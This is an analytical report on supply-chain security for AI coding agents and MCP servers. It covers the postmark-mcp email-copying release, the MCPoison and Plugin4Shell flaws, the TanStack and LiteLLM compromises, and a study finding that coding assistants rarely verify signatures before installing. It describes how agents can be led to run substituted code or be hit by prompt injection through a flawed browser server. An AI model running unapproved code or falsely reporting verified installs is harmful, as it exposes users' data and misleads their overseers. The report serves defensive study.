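Insisting on official names also has drawbacks. It would have left Slack's users with no MCP server when only unofficial ones existed, and it excludes every honest developer who writes a tool for someone else's service. For users willing to consider unofficial tools, a verified name identifies the publisher, who is still a stranger to them. In this case, users could have identified the publisher anyway, from a public profile and what Koi reports was a real name. Verifying both would not have revealed what version 1.0.16 would do.

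The official name mattered here mainly because Postmark can already read the messages it delivers, whether or not customers use its MCP server. Installing the official server gives no other company access to those messages, apart from whatever the user's AI provider sees. An unofficial package lets another party's code read them too, so the customer also needs a reason to trust that party.

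## Pinned plugins and servers that ran different code

A version pin would have protected users from the harmful release of postmark-mcp, but a pin works only if the software that applies it runs the code they approved. Researchers reported three ways this failed in 2025 and 2026. In each, the code could change while the record of the approval stayed the same.

| Finding | What someone approved | What the software went by | What could change unnoticed |
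|---|---|---|---|
| MCPoison (August 2025) | A command that launches an MCP server | The name of the entry that holds the command | The command |
| Plugin4Shell (September 2026) | A reviewed snapshot of a plugin's code | The snapshot it had requested | The code that arrived |
| Corelight's measurements (November 2026) | One release of a server | The release number | Other people's packages inside the server |

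MCPoison and Plugin4Shell were flaws that an attacker could have used. Corelight measured what happened on a workstation with no attacker involved.

### MCPoison: an approval attached to a name

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A Cursor project can include a configuration file listing the MCP servers it uses, and colleagues who share the project share that file. Each entry has a name and a command that launches the server. Cursor asked for approval when it first encountered an entry.

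Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, reported in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor attached this approval to the entry's name. If someone later changed the command but kept the name, Cursor ran the new command without asking each time the user opened the project. An attacker needed either access to the file on the user's machine or permission to edit the shared project, which dozens of people may have in a large team.

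The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 7.2 out of 10. According to Tenable, nobody exploited it before the disclosure. Check Point told Cursor about the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July, a week before Check Point published. Cursor's release notes did not mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version themselves and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers the approval prompt.

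The fix ensures that the command is the one the user approved, but the same command can start a different program. Many launch commands name a package without a version, so the launcher can fetch the latest one. An entry for postmark-mcp written this way would have been the same before and after the harmful release, so Cursor's repaired check would have found no change.

MCP also doesn't require hosts to check that a tool's definition is still the one the user approved. ReversingLabs quotes Dan Graves of the security company WitnessAI, who calls this the biggest gap in the protocol's security. A host could close the gap by storing a hash of each definition at approval and comparing later definitions against it. That would catch a server that rewrites its tool descriptions, but not one like postmark-mcp, whose definition stayed the same when its code changed.

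### Plugin4Shell: a request that nobody checked

Most developers keep their source code in Git, which records the history of a set of files. Each recorded state is a commit, and Git identifies it by a hash, usually 40 characters long. A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that tells the agent where to fetch each plugin, and it can pin a plugin to one commit. Someone can then review the code at that commit once and expect every user to receive the same code, even if the plugin's author later changes the repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes that GitHub's reference for its Copilot command-line agent describes pinned installs as immune to later changes.

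*Plugin4Shell*, which the security company AIR published on 17 September 2026, reports that four major coding agents requested the pinned commit but did not confirm that the files they received belonged to it. The four were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore get the agent to install different code, and the agent would still report a successful install at the pinned commit. Even a careful marketplace review and an accurate marketplace record would then not describe the code on the user's machine.

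The attacker had to control the plugin's repository. According to Digital Matters, this can happen when an author turns dishonest, a thief steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands, as has happened with skills already in use. This requirement is only partly reassuring, because a pin is supposed to guard against these same people. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, adds that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. A user with a harmless plugin could have received the substitute without doing anything.

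*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix that adds the missing check. After the download, it identifies which commit the files belong to and stops if that isn't the pinned commit. A hash makes this comparison very reliable, but pinning one doesn't protect against different code unless the comparison is made.

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. Their responses differed:

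| Agent | Response | What the public record showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, dated 16 June | The release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August | The changelog has the entry "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had no fix when AIR published | Digital Matters found no sign of one on 27 September |
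| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch the program, which it is retiring | Google had moved consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June |

On 26 October, Trent reported no later fix for Copilot. Gemini CLI users have to switch to another program to avoid the flaw.

As of 18 September, nobody had given the flaw a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability, and none of the four vendors had issued an advisory. Companies that find outdated software by comparing what they have installed with a list of CVEs would therefore have missed an old copy of Claude Code. Reading the release notes would not have helped, because they mentioned scrolling and dropped connections instead of the flaw.

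### How much rests on AIR's word

AIR has a commercial interest in this finding. It sells its own plugin marketplace and a plugin filter, and it reports that customers of both were unaffected. But the central claim doesn't depend on AIR alone, because OpenAI's changelog entry names the check that AIR said was missing. There is less public evidence for Claude Code, where the version number of the fix comes from AIR's account of what Anthropic confirmed.

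Some of AIR's larger claims should be treated with caution. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which seems inconsistent with MCPoison, a vulnerability from a year earlier in which an edit to a shared repository could replace an approved command. The "millions of agents" in its headline refers to agents that had the flaw, not to victims.

AIR also argues that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem, because the agent applies the pin. This is true of a marketplace that only points to other people's repositories. A marketplace could instead store and serve its own copy of each reviewed plugin, so that the plugin's author would no longer control the repository it is installed from. Any operator could do this, so the finding is a good reason to ask where a marketplace stores its plugins, but only a weak reason to buy from AIR.

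An agent that makes the comparison correctly still checks only the files in the commit. A plugin can also contain the address of a remote MCP server, and Red Hat (2026) points out that the server's operator can change what the server returns without a commit or review.

### How one release can contain changing code

Corelight's finding concerns code that the pin didn't cover. Most programs include a lot of other people's code. The packages that a program's author lists as required are its direct dependencies. Those packages usually need others, which are the program's indirect dependencies. Authors often accept a range of versions, such as "1.14.0 or any later version below 2.0.0", so that users get fixes without waiting for a new release of the program.

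A hypothetical weather server at release 2.0.0 needs a package called web-client in the range just given, and web-client needs url-parser at version 3.2.0 or later. A user pins the weather server to 2.0.0 and installs it on Monday. On Wednesday the maintainers of both packages publish new versions. On Thursday the launcher rebuilds the server.

| Package | Monday | Thursday, without a lock file | Thursday, with a lock file from Monday |
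|---|---|---|---|
| weather-server (pinned by the user) | 2.0.0 | 2.0.0 | 2.0.0 |
| web-client (direct dependency) | 1.14.0 | 1.14.1 | 1.14.0 |
| url-parser (indirect dependency) | 3.2.0 | 3.2.1 | 3.2.0 |

A lock file lists the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, often with a hash of each. An installer that follows the file fetches those versions and rejects any package whose hash doesn't match the recorded one. Without a lock file, the Thursday build still installs the weather server at 2.0.0, the version the user pinned, but two of the build's three packages are new.

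The build without the lock file is safer for the user if web-client 1.14.1 repairs a flaw, and more dangerous if an attacker published it. *mcp-lock*, a program that records which servers ran and checks them at later starts, cites a real case with the same version numbers. In March 2026, attackers compromised version 1.14.1 of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and projects that accepted compatible versions from 1.14.0 upwards upgraded to it automatically. A narrower range gives little protection. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* warns that the attackers it discusses used the smallest kind of release, which even strict ranges usually accept.

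### Fifteen sets of packages in five weeks

Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports how often such changes happened on one administrator's workstation in the lab of Corelight, a network security company. James Lagermann examined the MCP servers that the workstation's AI assistants used. The configuration named an exact release, package version or commit for every server.

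One server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the MCP developer kit and the packages that handle encryption and login tokens.

A lock file did not necessarily help. The developers of one community server had published one with hashes, but the launcher did not use it. Whenever the launcher rebuilt the server, it read the package's declared dependencies instead and selected about 60 packages afresh from the Python Package Index, the main public registry for Python. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, and most of those starts reused a stored copy, but the store held 19 builds of the same release, or about one every two days.

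Most of the new versions were probably routine, and Zorz does not report that any was malicious. But anyone able to publish a new version of one of those packages, within the range the server accepted, could have run code with the server's access, without approval from anyone at Corelight and without changing the server's version number. In a single week, the servers on this workstation connected more than 1,600 times to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

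Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, about two thirds, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry. Some of the 23 would do this at every launch, so the code they run could change from one day to the next. The rest would do it only when someone installed the server or built its container image, and the code would stay the same until the next install or build. The 35 servers were not a random sample, so two thirds is not an estimate for MCP servers in general.

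Lagermann says every administrator he has talked to was using at least one server with this problem. His claim is an impression from conversations, but it fits the catalogue review. If two thirds of servers have the problem and an administrator picks five at random, the chance that none has it is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. He notified the maintainers of the 23 servers or the services that list them. One company that hosts an exchange for AI agents now checks submissions for the problem, and one vendor is repackaging its server.

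### Freezing a server, and what Corelight's test showed

Corelight then froze five servers by pinning each to a commit, installing everything once from a lock file with hashes, launching the installed copy directly and switching off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started the servers 457 times. At the end, each server's list of installed packages matched the list Corelight had recorded on the day of installation.

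A frozen server has no reason to fetch anything at launch, so the 457 starts are weaker evidence than 457 independent tests would be. At the earlier pace of one build every two days, a single server would have gone through about seven builds in those two weeks, but the frozen ones went through none. That difference is good evidence that the method stops the launcher from bringing in new packages. Corelight compared lists of packages, so the result doesn't show whether someone with access to the machine could have edited the files.

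Pinning a container image by its hash also pins the program's dependencies, because the image includes them. Pinning only the source code and building a new image each week can bring in different dependencies, unless the build follows a lock file.

### Freezing against patching

The longer a server stays frozen, the more likely it is that someone has found a flaw in one of its packages, although an old package isn't necessarily vulnerable. Some packages may already be out of date when the server is frozen, because a lock file is only as recent as its author's last update. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, including some that were important for security.

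A simple model shows the trade. Suppose a server takes in new versions every *T* days, and a hijacked version of one of its packages stays on the registry for *w* days, where *w* is less than *T*. If the timing is random, the server picks up the hijacked version with probability *w*/*T*. A genuine repair waits *T*/2 days on average before it reaches the server. For a hijack that lasts six hours:

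| Interval between updates | Chance of picking up the hijacked version | Average wait for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 12.5% | 1 day |
| 30 days | 0.8% | 15 days |
| Never | 0 | No repair arrives |

The product of the chance and the wait is *w*/2 for any finite interval *T*, so changing the schedule only exchanges one risk for the other. Which risk is worse depends on the case. Zorz notes that hijacked releases may be available for only minutes or hours, which favours slow updates, but fast updates are better when attackers already know about a serious flaw.

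A pinned copy of a server misses later fixes. A recent example is the reference Git server for MCP, which lets an agent work with a Git repository. According to rulestack (2026), in *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out of its*, the server has one setting to confine it to a chosen repository, but a flaw let it reach outside that repository until release 2026.10.28. Someone who had pinned an earlier release and locked every dependency would still have the flaw.

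Pinning makes no difference when a flaw will never be fixed, because the latest version has the same flaw as the pinned one. Users have to replace the server instead. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that the security company Glow found four high-severity flaws in reference servers that their maintainers have abandoned. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser, and it allows a prompt injection to run any command on the user's machine. The maintainers archived that server in May 2025 and will not fix it. The abandoned packages that Glow counted have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, a figure that will include automated downloads. Nobody has yet seen an attack that uses the flaws.

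Updating only when there is a reason to, rather than on a schedule, avoids much of the trade-off in the model. Every night, Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities. If he finds one, he updates the server the next morning and records the change. The code stays frozen the rest of the time, so there are few opportunities for a hijacked release to get in. This works only for published vulnerabilities. A nightly search of CVE lists would have missed Plugin4Shell and would miss the flaws in the abandoned servers, because none of them have CVE numbers.

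Docker, whose software builds and runs container images, reviews updates to the servers in its MCP catalogue before users receive them. It pins servers to a commit, and moving the pin requires a formal request that shows the new code. Two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, read the changes and label their risk, and a person decides whether to accept them. Reading only the changes is far less work than rereading a whole server. Docker acknowledges that agents which read untrusted code become untrusted themselves, so much depends on how closely the person reads the changes. The review also has to cover the lock file, where a one-line change can bring in thousands of lines of third-party code.

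### What a working pin proves

If the agent compares what it received with the pin, the installer follows the lock file, and nobody has altered the files since, the user knows that today's code is the same as the code someone recorded. If that person recorded version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, the pin preserves the code that secretly copies outgoing emails.

A pin, like any integrity check, is only as useful as the review behind it. If an expert read the server's own code but none of its 69 packages, the lock file also pins a great deal of code the expert never read. Pinned code can also return different results over time, for instance when it passes calls to a remote service.

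Freezing a server's code can still be useful before anyone has read it. If an expert examines the frozen copy months later, the findings apply to every run since installation, including any that already caused harm.

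## The TanStack releases: malicious packages with valid build records

Pinning keeps a program the same from one run to the next, but it doesn't show where the program came from. Build provenance is meant to link the packaged file to its source code, so that a review of the source also applies to the file. On 11 May 2026, however, attackers published 84 malicious package versions whose build records were cryptographically valid.

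### How a package gets its build record

Many open-source projects build their releases on a hosted service such as GitHub Actions, which runs a script from the project's repository on a fresh machine. Two newer systems rely on this setup.

The first, trusted publishing, controls who may upload a package. The maintainers tell the registry once which repository and build script may publish it. When the script runs, the build service can issue a short-lived identity token that names the script and repository. The registry accepts the upload if the token matches the maintainers' setting. The project then needs no permanent upload token, which an attacker could steal and use months later.

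The second, Sigstore, is a free public signing service. It checks the same identity token and issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties a one-time key to the build script's identity. The build job signs its record with that key, and Sigstore adds the signature to a public log. On npm, the record contains the package's hash, the repository, the commit and the build script.

A user relying on such a record has to check the signature, the hash and the origin. Software can check the signature and the hash without help, but somebody has to supply the expected repository and build script for it to check the origin, as Stacklok does for GitHub's MCP server in ToolHive.

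### What Build Levels 1, 2 and 3 require

SLSA, the specification that grades the integrity of software builds, has three levels for the build itself. SLSA's *Build* defines them by what the build platform does:

| Level | What the platform must do | What the user can verify | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatically produce a record of who built the package, how, and from what | The contents of the record, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as a build from the wrong commit |
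| 2 | Run as a hosted service that generates and signs the record itself | That the signature is authentic | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | Also stop builds from influencing one another, and keep the signing secrets away from the project's own build steps | The same signature | Tampering during the build |

According to the specification, forging a Level 1 record is trivial, and forging a Level 2 record takes a deliberate attack that "may be easy to perform". Forging a Level 3 record requires exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond the abilities of most attackers.

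The signature looks the same to a user at SLSA Levels 2 and 3, but the user is trusting different parties. According to SLSA's reply to reports on the TanStack case, a user at Level 2 trusts every developer who can influence the build, because the project controls the build environment. At Level 3, the user trusts the build platform instead.

Level 2 is still useful against impostors. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have obtained a valid record, but it would have named the publisher's own repository, because the publisher did not control Postmark's. A user who checked the origin would have rejected the package.

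### Eighty-four versions in six minutes

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. One of its packages gets more than 12 million downloads a week, according to the security company Socket, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. Between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May, attackers published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages. They got their own code to run inside the project's release job and used the job's identity to upload the packages, so they did not need to steal an npm token or edit the release script.

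The public advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), rates the incident critical, at 9.6 out of 10. Installing an affected version started a program that collected cloud, GitHub and npm credentials from the machine and sent them to the attackers. The program also looked up other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malicious code.

The attack spread to more than 170 packages, by SLSA's count, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. Infosecurity Magazine also names the Python packages mistralai, which connects programs to Mistral's models, and guardrails-ai, which checks what models receive and return. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had a ransom incident that began with the TanStack packages. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intruders reached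 the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

The build records for the malicious TanStack packages listed the correct build service, repository and script on the project's main branch. They did not differ from the records for legitimate packages.

The build records correctly identified TanStack's release job, running on GitHub's machines, as the origin of the packages. A user might also reasonably have taken them to mean that the packages contained what the named source code produces, but this was false because the malicious program was not in TanStack's source.

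### Whether the records were Level 2 or Level 3

StepSecurity, a security company, and several reports said that the packages had valid records at Level 3, SLSA's strongest build level. The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. If so, the releases don't show that Level 3 failed.

The SLSA project has an interest in that answer, but the published definitions and TanStack's own account are enough to confirm it. The account, written by TanStack's creator, Tanner Linsley, and reprinted in traeai's *Postmortem*, describes how an earlier, less trusted job affected the release job and how code inside the release job obtained that job's identity. Level 3 rules out both, so the build platform did not meet it, even though the signatures were valid.

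Linsley notes that a researcher had documented this kind of interference between GitHub jobs in 2024, two years before the attack. Anyone who had assessed the platform against the Level 3 requirements could therefore have found that it fell short. If nobody could have known about the weakness beforehand, a sceptic could fairly object that Level 3 is impossible to refute, since any platform that failed in this way would be judged never to have qualified.

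The objection does point to a practical problem. Users can verify a record's signature themselves, but the record doesn't show whether the platform isolates its builds from one another, so they have to rely on someone else for that. A "Level 3" label is therefore only as reliable as the assessment of the platform. In this case, the people who applied the label seem to have inferred it from the valid signatures.

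SLSA also claims that a true Level 3 platform would have blocked this attack, and Linsley's analysis supports the claim. He identifies three weaknesses and judges that the attack needed all of them, and a Level 3 platform would have removed two.

The third was a setting in one of TanStack's own scripts, which SLSA doesn't cover. Level 3 would have closed this route but not made the project safe in general, because attackers can use the same kind of mistake to steal publishing credentials. Reaching Level 3 on GitHub also makes a project's users depend on whoever controls a shared build script, because the project has to call that script instead of writing its own.

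### Intent is missing from every record

StepSecurity and the SLSA project disagree about the level but agree that a build record identifies the process that made a package and does not show whether that process did what its owners wanted. The SLSA project writes that "the evidence is accurate, but the build was not what the producer intended."

This limit applies at every level, since even a perfectly isolated platform will build a hidden function added to the source. Level 3 makes it much more likely that the package is what the source and declared settings produce, but somebody still has to judge the source and settings themselves.

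A project can require a person to approve each release, to confirm that it is intended. TanStack had no such step, which Linsley lists among the things that could have been better, since any code running in the release job could obtain permission to publish. But an approval is only as reliable as the account used to give it, as the attack on LiteLLM later showed.

### Testing the proposed remedies on the TanStack case

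Verification guides most often recommend checking that a package came from the expected builder. All 84 versions would have passed this check, because the service, repository and script were all correct. The check is still worth making, since it catches impostors and packages built outside the usual system, but it can't detect a stranger's code inside that system.

The state of the publishing runs would have given the attack away. GitHub marks each run of a script as a success or a failure, and both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, because the attackers' code broke the project's tests. The script's own publishing step never ran. The uploads came from the malicious code directly, a few seconds before each run ended:

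| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Upload reaches npm (UTC) | 19:20:39 | 19:26:14 |
| Run ends in failure | 19:20:47 | 19:26:20 |
| Gap | 8 seconds | 6 seconds |

An alert for packages from failed runs could therefore have gone off before 19:21, but TanStack had no alerts. Linsley writes in his summary that outside researchers found the attack within 20 minutes, although in his timeline the first public report came at about 19:50, half an hour after the first upload.

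SLSA suggests that such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic, because it would have given TanStack a head start of about half an hour, and much of the later delay came from npm's rule against withdrawing a package that other packages depend on. TanStack could only deprecate the versions, which it began doing at about 21:00, and ask npm's staff to remove them.

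An automatic hold would have achieved more than an alert. If npm had held each upload until its run ended and rejected those from failed runs, it would have stopped all 84 versions, with a delay of a few seconds. Standard tools for checking SLSA records do not check whether the run succeeded. They could start to, but attackers would adapt. Linsley considers the broken tests luck and expects that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Rejecting uploads from failed runs would also block a few good packages, because some legitimate runs fail after a successful release, for instance during clean-up.

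Signed records of source code changes would not have helped, because the attackers' code entered during the build. SLSA version 1.2 added levels for source code, under which a signed record shows who made a commit, whether the branch was protected and whether the change met the project's review requirements. The two commits that triggered the TanStack releases were routine fixes, and a maintainer had merged both, so accurate records would have shown nothing wrong. Source records are meant for cases in which the build is sound but somebody has slipped bad code into the repository.

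Independent rebuilding is the most promising remedy here. Another party builds the same source on separate machines and either distributes the result or compares it with the official package. The attackers had contaminated files on TanStack's build service. A rebuilder elsewhere would not have used those files, so its packages would have lacked the malicious program, and a comparison would have shown the difference.

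The comparison works best with reproducible builds, in which the same source and instructions always produce exactly the same file. Many builds aren't reproducible because, for example, they record the build time or use whatever version of a dependency is current. Two untampered builds then differ, and someone has to decide whether each difference matters. Rebuilding also takes time, so it protects only users who wait for the result before they install. It doesn't help when the malicious code is in the source, because the rebuilt package would contain it too.

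Few organisations could run all these checks on every package they use. SLSA proposes that a trusted verifier run them once and publish a signed summary. This would save work, but the summary would only be as good as the checks the verifier chose. A verifier that checked only for valid signatures and expected builders would have approved every malicious TanStack version.

### MCP servers are ordinary packages

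TanStack's libraries are mostly for websites, and the attack did not specifically target AI agents. It matters for agents because MCP servers reach users through the same registries, with the same kind of build records and long chains of dependencies. The server that Corelight followed for five weeks had 69 packages. A valid build record for a server covers only how the server's own package was built, so each dependency that a launcher fetches later needs its own record.

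Agents also install packages themselves. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports measurements by Bloom Security, which sells protection against such risks. Agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer, and the number can approach 350 on developers' machines, not counting dependencies in either case. People are unlikely to read build records one by one at that pace, so the checks have to be automatic or done by the agents themselves.

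Anyone who had pinned a TanStack package and all its dependencies in a lock file before 11 May would have kept the clean versions, as long as the installer followed the lock file. After the attack, OSV recommended pinning to an earlier version. For most of the packages, the last good release was from March, so users would have missed very little by waiting to update.

### Later attacks and flaws in 2026

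The TanStack case was not a one-off. The table includes an earlier attack from March for comparison:

| Case | Build record or signature | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Build record absent | Nothing |
| OpenAPI React Query Codegen, August | Valid build records on all ten malicious versions | The origin of the builds |
| dForge's MCP server, September | Valid build record | The origin of the build, down to the attacker's own commit |
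| Flaw in npm's trusted publishing, October | A record would probably have been valid | A repository with the expected name |
| LiteLLM, October | Valid signature | That LiteLLM's release system had made the release |

LiteLLM is an open-source program that gives developers a single interface to more than 100 language models. It also has an MCP gateway, which controls agents' access to tools. PyPI (2026), the main Python registry, traced the March attack to an upload token that leaked through a compromised dependency. A thief who has only an upload token can't make a build service sign anything, so a user who required a build record would probably have been safe. But after the attack, LiteLLM still listed build provenance as a future plan. Its legitimate releases had no build records either, so users would not have noticed anything unusual about the malicious releases lacking them.

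The August case was part of the same campaign as the TanStack attack. The compromised package generates code for web applications. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found valid provenance on every malicious version.

### An MCP server with an honest record of a dishonest commit

The September case involved an MCP server directly. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. On 9 September, someone used a maintainer's account for 105 minutes to change the source of @dforge-core/dforge-mcp and publish it through the project's own release script. The malicious release was the latest version for about 36 minutes. It ran the attacker's code when a user launched the server, so a scan that only monitored installation would not have detected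 it.

Here the build record correctly identified the attacker's commit as the source of the package. An independent rebuild would have produced the same malware, and Level 3 isolation would have made no difference. CloudSEK concluded that provenance shows where an artefact was built but does not establish whether its source can be trusted.

Source records would have had a better chance of stopping this attack than the TanStack one. If users had accepted only commits reviewed by a second person, an attacker with one stolen account could not have met the requirement. But many small projects have only one maintainer and couldn't meet it either. CloudSEK instead recommends an alert whenever someone changes what triggers a release script. In this attack, that change came 14 minutes before the script was able to publish.

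The record is still in Sigstore's public log, where investigators can use it to identify the exact commit. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organisation.

### When a trusted name changes hands

The October flaw affected the setting that trusted publishing depends on. Adebayo explains that npm identified a trusted repository by its name rather than its permanent ID number. GitHub names can change hands, for example after an owner renames an account, so someone who took over an old name could have counted as the trusted publisher without stealing any credentials. Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub, which owns npm, fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

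A build record from such a newcomer would have been genuine and would have named the repository that users expected. Users could have told the two repositories apart only by comparing their permanent IDs. Bloom says it stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. This shows that agents do install such packages, but an exposed package is not necessarily malicious.

### LiteLLM's second attack

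LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. The changes included a separate repository for releases, trusted publishing and signed container images, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum. On 21 October attackers got past all of these measures, and LiteLLM later acknowledged that its release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version.

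*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that the company had exposed in May and never revoked. The intruder used it to gain several staff members' access, then made the release system build from a different repository. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about 103 minutes. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads, including automated ones. An MCP server that accepted new LiteLLM versions and rebuilt every two days, like the one at Corelight, would have had about a 3.6% chance of installing the malicious version (103 minutes out of 2,880).

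LiteLLM required human approval for each release, normally from a special account tied to a device in the company's office. Staff had relaxed the rule that same week to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The intruder had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang add that the intruder had an owner's access and could have removed the rule anyway.

Full build provenance might have helped, depending on what it listed. A record that named only the release repository and its script would have looked normal. Under SLSA, a record should also list the main inputs to the build, and a complete list would have included the unfamiliar repository. A user who checked the source as well as the builder could then have rejected the release.

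Comparing the LiteLLM package with its public source did reveal the tampering. The security company SafeDep compared the hash of every file in the published source archive with LiteLLM's repository (Singh, 2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*). One configuration file had a line that appeared in no public commit, and the installable packages had three extra files.

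But the comparison also showed harmless differences. The archive didn't match the commit LiteLLM had labelled version 1.107.0, and was closer to a later one. Four other files contained small edits that were also in the legitimate version 1.106.2. A rule that rejected every mismatch would have blocked version 1.106.2 too, so LiteLLM's users could not have automated this check until the project made its releases match its source.

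## An experiment on whether coding assistants check before installing

When a coding assistant installs software, the language model, the host, or the installer (the program that fetches packages and puts them in place) has to check signatures and build records before the software runs. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) measured how often models check without being told to. The assistant opened a signature, build record or similar file in time to affect its decision in only nine of 1,920 trials, and it never ran a command to verify one.

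### Six projects, nine copies of each

Shan, a researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, used six real research software projects, three for supercomputing and three for quantum computing. Shan used a recorded random seed to order a list of 87 candidates, then took the first three in each group that passed a set of screening rules, so the choice did not depend on which projects looked promising.

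The study covered four classes of trust signal:

- A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components that a program contains.
- A signed release is an archive of the software with the maintainers' signature.
- A build attestation is a signed build record like those on the TanStack packages.
- A channel declaration states which accounts and channels speak for the project, usually in a file called SECURITY.md.

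Shan made nine copies of each project and asked assistants to install them:

| Copy | What Shan changed | Trials | Signal opened in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 384 | 0 |
| SBOM | Added a valid SBOM | 192 | 1 |
| Signed release | Added a signature from the identity the project declares | 192 | 0 |
| Signed release, wrong issuer | Added a signature from a different identity | 192 | 1 |
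| Build attestation | Added an attestation from the declared identity | 192 | 4 |
| Build attestation, wrong issuer | Added an attestation from a different identity | 192 | 0 |
| Channel declaration | Added a SECURITY.md file | 192 | 2 |
| All four signals | Added all four, all valid | 192 | 0 |
| Conflicting metadata | Made the project's own files disagree | 192 | 1 |

The wrong-issuer copies would have looked like forged or hijacked releases to anyone who checked. The conflicts in the last copy came from real projects. Shan (2026) audited 117 of them in *Does Research Software Agree with Itself?* and found, for example, citation files that described a paper about the software instead of the software.

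The main study used three models. Claude Sonnet 5 is typical of the models behind commercial coding tools, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the cheapest current hosted model, and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B is a small open model that Shan ran on an ordinary Apple computer. Each model ran under two hosts, one that asked for approval before every command and one that ran commands directly. A script granted all 4,498 approval requests, so the study tested the effect of having to ask, but not the effect of a person who might refuse. Asking made no visible difference. Three of 960 trials were positive when the host asked for approval, and six of 960 were positive when it didn't.

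### What counted as opening a signal

An assistant counted as having opened a signal if the logs showed that it read or fetched one of the signal files before deciding to install or refuse. A file it read afterwards could not have influenced the decision. Reading the README did not count. A refusal without opening anything counted as caution rather than verification.

If the assistant never installed the software, anything it opened before the session ended counted as a check. This was the case in three of the nine positive trials, in which the assistant ran out of turns or produced unreadable output. In the other six, it opened a file and then installed the software.

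Shan counted a trial as "checking" only if the assistant ran a verification command and the log contained the result. No trial met this standard, including those with the more capable models that Shan tested separately. The trials with wrong-issuer copies therefore did not test whether models can recognise a bad signature, because no assistant obtained a verification result.

### Why Shan fixed the plan in advance

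Shan pre-registered the study by depositing the hypothesis, the projects, the definitions and the planned analysis on 22 August 2026, eight days before the first trial. Shan departed from this plan only once, to replace a local model that had produced no usable output in pilot trials.

A study with nine copies, six projects, three models and two hosts allows many comparisons, and some will look striking by chance. For example, assistants opened the build attestation in 4 of 192 trials and opened nothing in the 384 control trials. An ordinary exact test on those two figures gives a *p*-value of about 0.012, which many researchers would report as significant. Shan had committed to a single test that pooled all the copies with signals, which ruled out picking this comparison afterwards.

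The published 95% intervals for the attestation (0.8% to 5.2%) and the control (0% to 1.0%) overlap slightly, although Shan describes the attestation as the only signal whose interval lies entirely above the control's.

### What the *p*-value of 0.50 shows

The registered test compared the seven kinds of copy with added signals (8 positive trials out of 1,344) against the control (0 out of 384). Shan had planned a regression, but it can't produce a valid estimate when one group has no positive trials. The registered fallback shuffled the labels "signal" and "control" among each project's trials 10,000 times and counted how often the result was at least as extreme as the real one. This happened in about half the shuffles, giving *p* = 0.50.

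The data are therefore quite compatible with signals making no difference, but eight positive trials are too few to show that they make none. All eight were trials with signals, which is the split most favourable to the signals. Even so, the result was far from significant, because trials with signals made up 78% of those compared and all eight would fall among them by chance about 13% of the time (0.78⁸).

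The control is also a weak comparison because it had no added files to open. If assistants had often opened signals, the test would have detected a difference just because the control had none.

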